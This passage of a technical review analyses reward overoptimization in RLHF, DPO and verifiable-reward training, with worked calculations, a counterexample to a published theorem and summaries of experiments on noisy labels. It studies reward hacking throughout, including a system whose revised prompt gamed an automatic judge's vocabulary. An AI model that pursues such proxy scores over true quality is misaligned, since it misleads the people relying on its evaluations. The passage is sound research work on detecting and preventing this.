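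*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) handles restarts similarly. It retrains the reward model partly on comparisons that capture how the policy has changed, so that the reward model keeps up with the policy. Each new round starts from the base models and uses the previous round's models only to generate better training data, so the gains over two rounds also come from new data.

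Retraining the reward model can also make alignment worse. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this can happen. A standard policy update treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's answers will become the reward model's next training data. In what the paper calls alignment collapse, the policy can move towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can then reinforce the mistake.

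They first demonstrated this in a small artificial problem. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and true quality was highest at one target point. The reward model, a small neural network, was retrained across 4,000 rounds on its 50 most recent examples, all scored without error. The policy moved towards the target and then drifted away from it, so repeated retraining on correct feedback did not prevent the decline.

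Their remedy adds a correction to each answer's score. In its simplest form, the correction is proportional to the current reward model's score for the answer minus the previous reward model's score. If retraining has lowered an answer's score from 5 to 4, the reward model had probably overrated it, and the correction steers the policy away from similar answers. This version doesn't require knowing the answer's true quality. Another version uses true quality directly, and the policy reached the target with it in the artificial problem.

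Gauthier and colleagues then tried both versions on a billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds and compared the final models on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Another language model judged the answers. The version that used the labelling model's true preferences beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256. The version without them had a much weaker result, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Because the team compared only final models, this experiment doesn't show whether quality under standard training ever peaked and fell.

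In the artificial problem, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. A model that small can't be accurate everywhere, so correcting its scores for one kind of answer may make its scores for another less accurate. Standard retraining worked much better with larger reward models.

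## Can quality recover after overoptimization? A worked calculation

None of the policy experiments showed a clear recovery, but quality might have risen again if optimization had continued. In a small enough example, we can calculate a policy's quality at every strength of optimization. This shows that quality can recover after overoptimization, and what kind of errors in the reward model recovery requires.

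### Three answers and one wrong label

Zhu and colleagues used a toy problem with one prompt and three possible answers to explain overfitted reward models. The true reward is 1 for answer 1 and 0 for answers 2 and 3. People compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but answers 1 and 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring answer 3.

If answer 3 wins its only comparison, against answer 1, a reward model that fits the data completely eventually ranks answer 3 first. Zhu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent from equal scores moves each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. If answer 1 won 731 of its thousand comparisons with answer 2, these differences are 461 for answer 1, 1 for answer 3 and −462 for answer 2, so answer 1, the best answer, leads at first. With more training, the gap between the scores of answers 1 and 2 settles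 near 1, while answer 3 overtakes answer 1 and keeps pulling away. Training never corrects this, because the wrong label is the only information about answer 3.

Extra comparisons don't help unless they cover the rare pair. In the general version of the problem, a dataset of any size contains, on average, one comparison involving answer 3. About 37% of datasets contain exactly one, and its label is wrong in 27% of those, so complete fitting fails in this way for about one dataset in ten.

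To see how this damage affects the policy, suppose for illustration that the reward model stops training when its scores for the three answers are 1, 0 and 2, and that the starting model gives these answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The usual objective, average score minus β × KL, has an exact solution, which we get by multiplying each starting probability by e^(λ × score), where λ = 1/β, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A weaker KL penalty means a larger λ and stronger optimization.

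| λ | Answer 1 (= true reward) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

Early on, probability moves mostly from answer 2 to answer 1, because answer 3 starts out too rare to matter. By λ = 2.1, answers 2 and 3 are equally likely, and from then on answer 1 loses more probability to answer 3 than it gains from answer 2, while the learned score keeps rising.

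Training the reward model for longer makes this worse. If answer 3's score has reached 4 instead of 2, the true reward peaks at 0.42, at λ ≈ 0.8. In the 73% of cases where the single label is correct, answer 3 ends up with the lowest score and the true reward rises all the way to 1. Zhu and colleagues also simulated problems with 10 and 20 answers and only 60 comparisons, and strong optimization against the standard reward model lowered the true reward there too. They used a single random draw for each, so these runs show that the decline can happen but not how often.

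### The covariance rule

A general rule gives the direction of the curve at any λ. When λ increases slightly, each answer's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its score minus the policy's average score. Answers that score above the average become more likely and the others become less likely. The true reward therefore changes at the rate

slope = sum over answers of [ probability × true reward × (score − average score) ]

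This is the covariance of true reward and learned score under the current policy. It is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be better and negative when they tend to be worse.

The covariance depends only on the answers that the policy currently gives, and these change as λ grows. A reward model can rank the starting model's answers well, so that the first steps help, but rank the policy's later answers badly. In the example, the covariance is the probability of answer 1 multiplied by (1 − average score). It starts at 0.20, reaches zero when the average score is 1, and is −0.14 at λ = 5.

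Quality can't recover in this example. By the same rule, the average score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which is never negative, so once the average has passed 1 it stays above 1. Quality could recover only if the covariance became positive again, which would require some good answers to score higher than the bad answers that caused the decline.

We can also treat λ as a rough measure of training time. If each training step multiplies every answer's probability by e^(small constant × score) and rescales, the policy passes through exactly this family of distributions. PPO follows this path only loosely because it learns from a sample of answers and changes the probabilities of many answers at once.

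### A theorem that would rule out recovery

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) contains a theorem that appeared to settle the matter. The paper studies best-of-n sampling and similar ways of selecting among a model's answers. It replaces each answer's proxy score with its rank u among the starting model's answers, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The rank of the answer that best-of-n picks then has the density n·u^(n−1). This is the same kind of exponential weighting as before, with n − 1 in place of λ and log u in place of the score, so the covariance rule applies too.

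Theorem 1 of the paper applies to methods that meet two conditions. For any two optimization strengths, the ratio of the density at the higher strength to the density at the lower must rise with rank. The rate at which the log-density grows with strength must also rise with rank. Best-of-n and exponential weighting meet both conditions. According to the theorem, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as strength increases or has exactly one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim in their conference slides for any method that becomes more likely to pick high-scoring answers as its strength increases.

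The theorem would rule out a run that improves, declines and improves again, because that run has two turning points. The theorem allows four possible curves, which Khalaf and colleagues distinguish by how the true reward changes with rank at the two ends of the ranking.

| Regime | True reward as optimization strengthens | Slope at the lowest rank | Slope at the highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
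| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Positive | Negative |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Negative | Positive |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

Reward grokking resembles recovery but lacks the initial improvement. A developer who started from the untrained policy would see quality fall immediately and improve only later.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a true reward proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is the rank. This reward rises until u is about 0.92, then falls to zero at the top rank. With the reward scaled to a maximum of 1, best-of-n scores 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100.

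This illustration also shows a mistake in the test. The slope is zero at the lowest rank and negative at the highest, so according to the table the true reward should fall from the start, but it more than triples before falling. The slope at the highest rank does determine what happens when n is very large, but how the curve begins depends on more than the slope at the lowest rank, because at n = 1 every rank is equally likely and all of them affect the covariance.

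### A counterexample

The theorem itself also fails for some bounded true rewards. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.99, or above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. The reward model then correctly ranks the worst half of the answers at the bottom and the best one in ten thousand at the top, but it badly overrates the roughly 1% of answers ranked between 0.99 and 0.9999.

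The chance that the best of n answers has a rank below u is u^n, so the expected true reward is

(0.99^n − 0.5^n) + (1 − 0.9999^n)

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.39 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 |

With five answers, the highest-scoring one is usually in the large good region. With 500, it is usually in the bad band. With 50,000, about five answers rank above 0.9999, and best-of-n nearly always picks one of them. Quality first peaks at n = 6, falls to a low near n = 460, and passes its earlier peak at about n = 26,000.

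The theorem fails even without the sudden jumps in this true reward. If we replace each jump with a steep ramp covering a hundred-thousandth of the ranks, every value in the table changes by less than 0.04, and the rise, fall and second rise remain.

The proof misapplies a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The result is that as we move through a family of densities like these, the average of a fixed function can't change sign more often than the function itself does. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to the true reward multiplied by the growth rate of the log-density, but that growth rate depends on the strength of optimization. For best-of-n it is 1/n + log u, which changes sign at a different rank for every n. The product has one sign change at each n, but it is a different function each time, so Karlin's result doesn't limit how often the average changes sign.

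We can repair the theorem by applying Karlin's result to the true reward minus a constant c, which does stay fixed. The statistics paper *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011) uses the same method to prove that each distribution in a family has a single peak. If the true reward rises to one peak and then falls as the proxy rank increases, it crosses any level c at most twice, once going up and once going down. The expected true reward then also crosses every level at most twice, in the same order, so it has at most one peak. The same argument applies to a true reward with a single low point.

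This version needs a stronger condition on the densities than Khalaf and colleagues assume. According to *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024), a family of order r works for functions with up to r − 1 sign changes. Khalaf and colleagues assume order 2, which allows one sign change, but a single peak needs two and therefore order 3. Best-of-n and the exponential weighting satisfy the condition at every order, so for them the repaired theorem holds whenever the true reward has at most one turning point as a function of proxy rank, which excludes the counterexample.

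In two of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues chose the relationship between proxy and true reward themselves. One is the illustration with u^12. In the other, they used the true reward as the proxy for most answers but reversed the order of the best answers. Both relationships have a single peak, so neither experiment could have revealed the problem.

The error affects HedgeTune, their method for choosing n. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to find an n at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. If there is only one such point and it is a peak, it is the best choice. In the counterexample, the search could return either n = 6 or n = 460, and n = 460 is the worst choice available.

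### How a reward model could make such errors

Quality can therefore recover under a fixed reward model. It falls while optimization passes through answers that the reward model overrates, and rises if the answers ranked above them are good. This differs from large image classifiers, where recovery seems to happen because the model has absorbed its wrong labels. The calculation does not show whether a real reward model ever ranks answers in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues more generally that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular curve, because the outcome depends on where the proxy's errors lie.

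One plausible source is a reward model that adds points for quality to points for style. If it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 2 points for a confident tone, the three answers in the first example could be correct but hesitant (1 point), wrong and hesitant (0), and wrong but confident (2). A fourth answer, correct and confident, would get 3. If the starting model gives that fourth answer once in 100,000 tries, the true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.64 as before, falls to 0.26 at λ = 5, then climbs to 0.75 at λ = 8 and 0.96 at λ = 10.

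Evaluators reward style separately from quality. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used the vocabulary an automatic judge favoured. The share of answers whose reasoning passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

Quality recovers in this example only because the reward model still scores correct confident answers above incorrect ones. If correctness didn't affect the scores of confident answers, answers 3 and 4 would tie, the policy would never shift from one to the other, and quality would level off after the decline. Wang and colleagues expect such ties to be a basic feature of reward models, which compress many qualities into one number. They give the example of a flawed proxy that assigns the same reward to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

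The policy also has to find the fourth answer. The calculation adjusts all four probabilities exactly, but a real policy learns only from the answers it writes. It could settle on the wrong, confident answer before it ever writes the correct, confident one. Wolf and colleagues' policies lost variety in this way and did not recover.

A mixture of prompts could produce a recovery even if no single prompt did. Suppose half the prompts follow Khalaf's illustration, where the highest-ranked answers are bad. The other half are hard questions where only one answer in ten thousand is correct, and the reward model ranks the correct ones first. Each group has at most one turning point. The average true reward across both groups is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.34 at n = 12, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.50 at n = 50,000. The average recovers even though the first group never does. A developer who saw such a curve would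 do better with a small n for the first group and a large n for the second than with one value for both.

Random label errors seem less likely to produce a recovery in the average across prompts. They can put a bad answer at the top of the ranking on one prompt but not on the next, so the rises and falls on different prompts would tend to cancel out. A bias that annotators share seems more likely to produce a recovery, because it can put the same kind of answer in the same part of the ranking on many prompts.

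The experiments give limited support for either view. Gao and colleagues' single-peak formula held for best-of-n up to n = 60,000, well past the point where quality recovers in the counterexample. This suggests that their proxies had no large band of this kind, but Gao and colleagues trained those proxies on clean labels.

Khalaf and colleagues saw some late improvements with noisy labels. Following Coste's experimental design, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or 25% of them wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with fewer comparisons. In some of the runs with wrong labels, though, the true reward fell or stayed flat as n increased, then rose suddenly at large n. They coined the term "reward grokking" for these cases.

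This result is the closest any of the policy experiments comes to a recovery with noisy labels, but it is weak evidence. The true reward fell or stayed flat from the start, so the late rise was its first improvement. Khalaf and colleagues report the effect for proxies trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons but not for those trained on 46,000, which is hard to explain if the effect changes steadily with the amount of data. At the largest values of n, the result also depends on only one or two top-ranked answers per prompt, so a few answers that were good by chance could raise the curve. They leave the cause to future work.

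A more direct check of their data would be to average the true reward at each proxy rank over the 800 prompts, separately for each proxy, and look for a dip just below the top. With 12,600 answers per prompt, only about one ranks above 0.9999, so finding a band as narrow as the one in the counterexample would require a much larger pool.

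## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, whereas PPO trains it on scores from a separate reward model. The DPO policy fits the labels as a classifier does, but each update also changes the answers it writes. It could therefore get worse by memorizing wrong labels or by drifting towards answers that no label covers.

### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

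The derivation starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which also gave the policy in the three-answer example:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the rewards of two answers to the same prompt contain the same Z, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the DPO loss:

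loss = −log σ(gap), where gap = β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

The policy has to change a lot to fit a label. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's produces a gap of only 0.14. A gap of 3 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large because they multiply over several hundred words. A smaller β requires an even larger change for the same gap.

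### A decline within the first epoch

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Each run made one pass over about 92,000 comparisons. They tried seven values of β and three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different formulas to the same gap. IPO penalizes the gap's squared distance from a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches 1. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

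With a loose KL constraint, the win rate in most runs peaked after a quarter of the epoch, then fell while the KL kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, and its win rate fell almost immediately. The largest model's win rate declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gemma 2 2B showed similar trends on HH-RLHF.

Gao and colleagues' single-peak formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, which suggests that no large recovery occurred in the range the team covered. The team could have missed a small recovery, because it tested only a few checkpoints per run and the standard error of a win rate measured on 256 posts is about three percentage points.

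Like ranking accuracy, the training loss had almost no relation to the win rate, so it did not help find the peak. With IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

A decline this early can't come from memorizing repeated labels, because the policy has not yet trained on any pair twice. A wrong label can still push the policy in the wrong direction on its first use, but the correctly labelled pairs counteract it. This argument would be weaker if the same summaries appeared in many comparisons, which is how InstructGPT's reward model came to overfit in a single pass. Still, a decline that starts a quarter of the way through the first epoch is unlikely to be the rise in error that image networks show before interpolation, so there is no reason to expect the second descent that follows in those networks.

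### Where the probability goes

Rafailov and colleagues' own explanation is that the loss leaves most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss, because A is 100 times as likely as B in both:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
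| First | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Second | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |

C could be nonsense, and the loss would not change. Real prompts have an astronomical number of answers like C.

The team proves that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to answers outside the data. In its simplest example, one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever the two answers are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or almost zero. Inconsistent labels therefore give the policy one more way to drift, though it can also drift when the labels are consistent.

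To watch this happen, the team trained a small network to make three choices in a row, each from three options, so it could produce only 27 sequences. The network first learned to imitate three of these sequences and then trained on a single comparison. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the data. When the team repeated the DPO run, the probability ended up on different sequences.

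In language models, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. This isn't necessarily harmful. In the summary experiments, win rates rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only when their probability dropped further.

PPO drifts toward unfamiliar answers because the reward model scores them highly. In DPO, the policy doesn't generate any answers during training, so this drift is a side effect of raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Quality would recover only if probability moved back to good answers. Training on other prompts might cause this by accident, but the DPO loss doesn't depend on how good the unseen answers are.

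### Longer answers

The best-documented drift is toward longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer answers throughout training, even after their win rates stopped improving. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this growth to overfitting that suppresses the marker for the end of an answer.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much response length alone could explain a policy's implied reward. Length explained more of the reward in smaller models and in runs that stayed close to the starting model. They suspect that a model relies on simple features when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the starting model.

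That would fit the idea from the two-speed regression that a model learns length before anything subtler. But the regression produces a second descent only if later learning improves the model. Here the runs that moved further depended less on length, and past the peak they had lower win rates. This evidence is only suggestive, because it mostly compares runs with different values of β rather than early and late points in one run.

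The 2.8-billion-parameter model still peaked and then got worse when a length penalty was added to the loss, possibly more sharply than without the penalty. Longer answers therefore seem to be one symptom of the drift and not its whole cause.

### Training for several epochs

Some developers nevertheless get better models by training with DPO for several epochs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. After one epoch of DPO, accuracy on the training pairs was perfect, which the team took as a sign of strong overfitting, but its best model was trained for three epochs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, a one-epoch model scored 7.00 and the final three-epoch model scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, the win rate rose from 86.1% to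 90.6%.

The scores could miss a dip, because they come from finished models that the team seems to have trained in separate runs. The learning rate declines during each run, so a finished one-epoch model is not the same as a three-epoch model after its first epoch. The benefit of longer DPO training also depended on earlier training, since it made the model worse if the model had first spent more than one epoch imitating good answers.

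Two studies of narrower tasks also report gains after the first epoch. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) trained a model to avoid a topic it had been told not to mention. Its success rate was 65.6% before training and 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% after one, two and three epochs. There was no dip, but β was 0.5, which kept the model fairly close to its starting point. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO to train two 14-billion-parameter models on forecasting, with labels based on how events turned out. One plateaued at the fourth epoch and the other at the fifth. Both tasks have a fairly clear standard of success, so their labels probably contain fewer errors than ordinary human preferences.

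Performance has declined in longer runs on general preferences. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also trained on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, and one of their starting models was a pre-DPO version of Zephyr. After every epoch, they tested the policy on 805 prompts, with a Llama model judging its answers against the starting model's. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly, whichever model they started from, and they describe no recovery.

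The two results are compatible if three epochs brought Zephyr close to its peak and its developers stopped there. But epochs in the two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Barla and colleagues trained small add-on matrices with a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Tunstall and colleagues trained all the weights with a peak learning rate one twentieth as large.

Barla and colleagues prevented the decline with an ensemble. They trained two or three policies on separate parts of the data and favoured answers that every policy gave a reasonable probability. Win rates rose and then levelled off. Some of that stability might come only from slower training, since each policy had fewer pairs and so made fewer updates per epoch.

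In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO for ten epochs, apparently on only 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and tracked its factual accuracy on 22,267 questions. They also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average per-token probability of at least 95%.

| Point in training | Factual accuracy | Confident errors |
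|---|---|---|
| Start | 47.8% | 1,615 |
| Epoch 1 | 47.1% | 1,641 |
| Epoch 10 | 42.9% | 2,138 |

Confident errors peaked at 2,409 in epoch 8 and had fallen by 11% by epoch 10. But the model was then answering fewer questions correctly than at the start, and the team describes its accuracy as having collapsed. A developer who tracked only confident errors might think the model was recovering.

Factual accuracy is only one part of answer quality, and these comparisons were not designed to teach facts. Other abilities changed much less. After ten epochs, the model scored about a point below the base model used for comparison on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and matched it on a set of school mathematics problems. Still, neither of the two longer studies found the late improvement that would justify continuing to train through a decline.

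### What theory implies about flipped labels

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that a short training run can learn the right preferences from badly mislabelled data. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, and applies while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

In their setup, the model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Half the points cluster around one direction and half around another. One answer is correct throughout the first cluster and a different answer throughout the second, and each answer is a single token, a word or part of one. Every label then has the same chance ε of being flipped. If the clusters are far enough apart and

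ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c × e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and C and c are constants. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is below one in a trillion at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, so the guarantee is very weak when the clusters are loose.

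The result makes sense if we look at the start of training, when all the gaps are zero and every pair therefore pushes the model equally hard. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average push by 1 − 2ε but leaves its direction unchanged. The model goes wrong only if this push is smaller than the random variation between samples, which shrinks as N grows. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so a dataset with 40% flips needs about sixteen times as many as one with 10%.

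Once the model ranks most pairs correctly, the pairs no longer push it equally. The mislabelled ones push hardest, and memorization starts. The theorem doesn't cover this later stage, and it concerns only the ranking of pairs, not the quality of the model's answers, so it can't predict whether quality would decline or recover then. Its setup also has only two single-token answers to choose between, which leaves out the long unseen answers that cause trouble in practice.

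Im and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express a particular attitude, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. The model's internal features separated the two sides of one attitude, a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot affect each other), more clearly than the two sides of another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate for acausal trades. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both attitudes better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less noise.

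These results show accuracy at different flip rates, not how it changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Barla and colleagues followed checkpoints but did not vary the noise. Huang and colleagues provide a limited comparison of noise levels, because they also trained for one epoch on 3,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which probably has more wrong labels than UltraFeedback. The HH-RLHF model made more confident errors than the UltraFeedback model (1,718 against 1,630) but was slightly more accurate (47.5% against 47.2%). The datasets differ in many ways besides noise, and one epoch is too short to show a recovery.

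### Losses designed for wrong labels

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways to limit the effect of wrong labels. Im and Li list four such methods, among them conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO). Both need an estimate of the flip rate ε:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × (loss for the recorded label) + ε × (loss for the opposite label)

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the recorded label) − ε × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

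The second formula is CleanRM's correction with the same error rate in both directions.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-COV, a method that doesn't require knowing the flip rate. It adds an adjustable noise term to the gap of every pair, with a penalty of λ per unit of noise. If the policy strongly contradicts a label, attributing the disagreement to noise gives a lower loss than changing the policy.

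The table compares how hard each loss pushes the policy to agree with a recorded label, using ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.2 and leaving out the common factor β. In ordinary DPO, the push is proportional to σ(−gap). A gap of −3 means the policy strongly contradicts the label, as it would if it had learned the right preference and the label were wrong. The last row shows a remedy from Huang and colleagues that caps the gap, here at 3.

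| Loss | Push at gap −3 | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| DPO-COV, noise term only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| DPO with a ceiling | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

cDPO pulls the gap back once it exceeds 1.39, the point at which the policy's implied confidence in the label reaches 80%. That keeps the policy from moving indefinitely, but the policy can still lower its loss by memorizing a wrong label up to the same point. rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair. Like CleanRM's correction, it never stops rewarding larger gaps, so long training could make memorization worse.

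When a label strongly contradicts the policy, the noise term in DPO-COV reduces that label's effect on the policy update to about a fifth of its usual size. This happens whether the label is wrong or is correct but not yet learned, because the loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Like iterative data smoothing, DPO-COV would therefore discount correct labels that go against a bias the annotators share.

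Chen and colleagues handle length separately by adding a fixed bonus per token to the implied reward, so that length can explain part of a preference without any change in the policy. If the bonus is 0.01 per token and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, length accounts for a reward gap of 1. Another term rewards the policy for keeping probability on a chosen set of baseline answers, such as the preferred answers in the data, which counters the drift towards unseen answers. For the full method, they prove error bounds on corrupted data that match the best known rates for clean data.

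The ceiling doesn't weaken the push from wrong labels until the policy has fitted them. It still helped in Huang and colleagues' ten-epoch run, which used a lower ceiling for prompts where the starting model was unsure. Factual accuracy ended at 47.6%, almost where it began, compared with 42.9% for ordinary DPO. Much of the damage from ordinary DPO therefore seems to have come from widening the gaps without limit, which it does with correct labels too.

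## Reinforcement learning with wrong automatic grades

Nobody knows exactly which human preference labels are wrong, so estimates of a model's true quality during training are always partly guesses. Mathematics and code avoid this problem because a program can compare a model's final answer with an answer key or run its code against tests. Using these results as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The feedback isn't human, but researchers can corrupt a known fraction of the grades, train a model on them, and still measure its accuracy with the correct ones.

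RLVR also combines two processes that are usually separate in training on human feedback. The model writes new answers throughout the run, as in policy optimization, but the questions and their answer keys can repeat. A wrong key can therefore mislead the model on every pass, as a wrong preference label can mislead a reward model.

### How grading errors enter the learning equation

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for RLVR. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker grades each one 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average grade from each grade, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

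The checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). If these errors happen at rates FP and FN, correct answers earn 1 − FN on average and wrong answers earn FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. J is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the analysis, p changes at the rate

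dp/dt = −η × J × [p(1 − p)]² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model learns or unlearns.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and half are correct. With FP = 20% and FN = 10%, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. J is 0.7, and p falls about 70% as fast as it would with perfect grades. With FP = 60% and FN = 50%, the checker accepts 25 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. J is −0.1, and p rises about a seventh as fast as it fell in the first case.

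Rad and colleagues tested both settings, among others, by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code. They drew each error independently. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
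| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The paper concludes that noise with a positive J changes how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the noisier runs could have been heading for a lower final accuracy.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear, but their formulas for late training predict faster progress in the run with only false positives. The start of training explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the grades vary much less when all the errors are false negatives than when they are all false positives, so dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the updates about 2.3 times as large.

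### Can accuracy fall and then rise?

For a single question with fixed error rates, the equation has no turning point. Accuracy moves steadily towards 100% or 0%, or towards a value in between if there is a KL penalty. This is a special case of the covariance rule for learned rewards, since the covariance between correctness and grade is p(1 − p)J. In the earlier calculation, the covariance changed sign as the policy's answers changed, which cannot happen with fixed error rates. Rad and colleagues note that their equation also allows error rates to vary during training, but leave that case to future work.

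Average accuracy over many questions can still turn twice. Suppose a third of the questions are moderately difficult and have correct keys, a third are easy yes-or-no questions with wrong keys, and a third are hard and have correct keys. A wrong key on a yes-or-no question rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong one, so J = −1. Solving the equation for each group gives:

| Time (η × t) | Moderate, correct key | Easy, wrong key | Hard, correct key | Average |
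|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 1% | 47% |
| 2 | 72% | 82% | 1% | 52% |
| 12 | 97% | 7% | 6% | 37% |
| 20 | 99% | 2% | 54% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 1% | 97% | 66% |

Average accuracy improves, declines and improves again, although the checker never changes. As in the regression with two speeds, the damage is permanent, but later learning outweighs it. The example treats the questions as independent and describes accuracy on the training questions. Held-out accuracy would follow the same path only if both the damage and the later learning carried over to new questions.

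### Two experiments that seem to disagree

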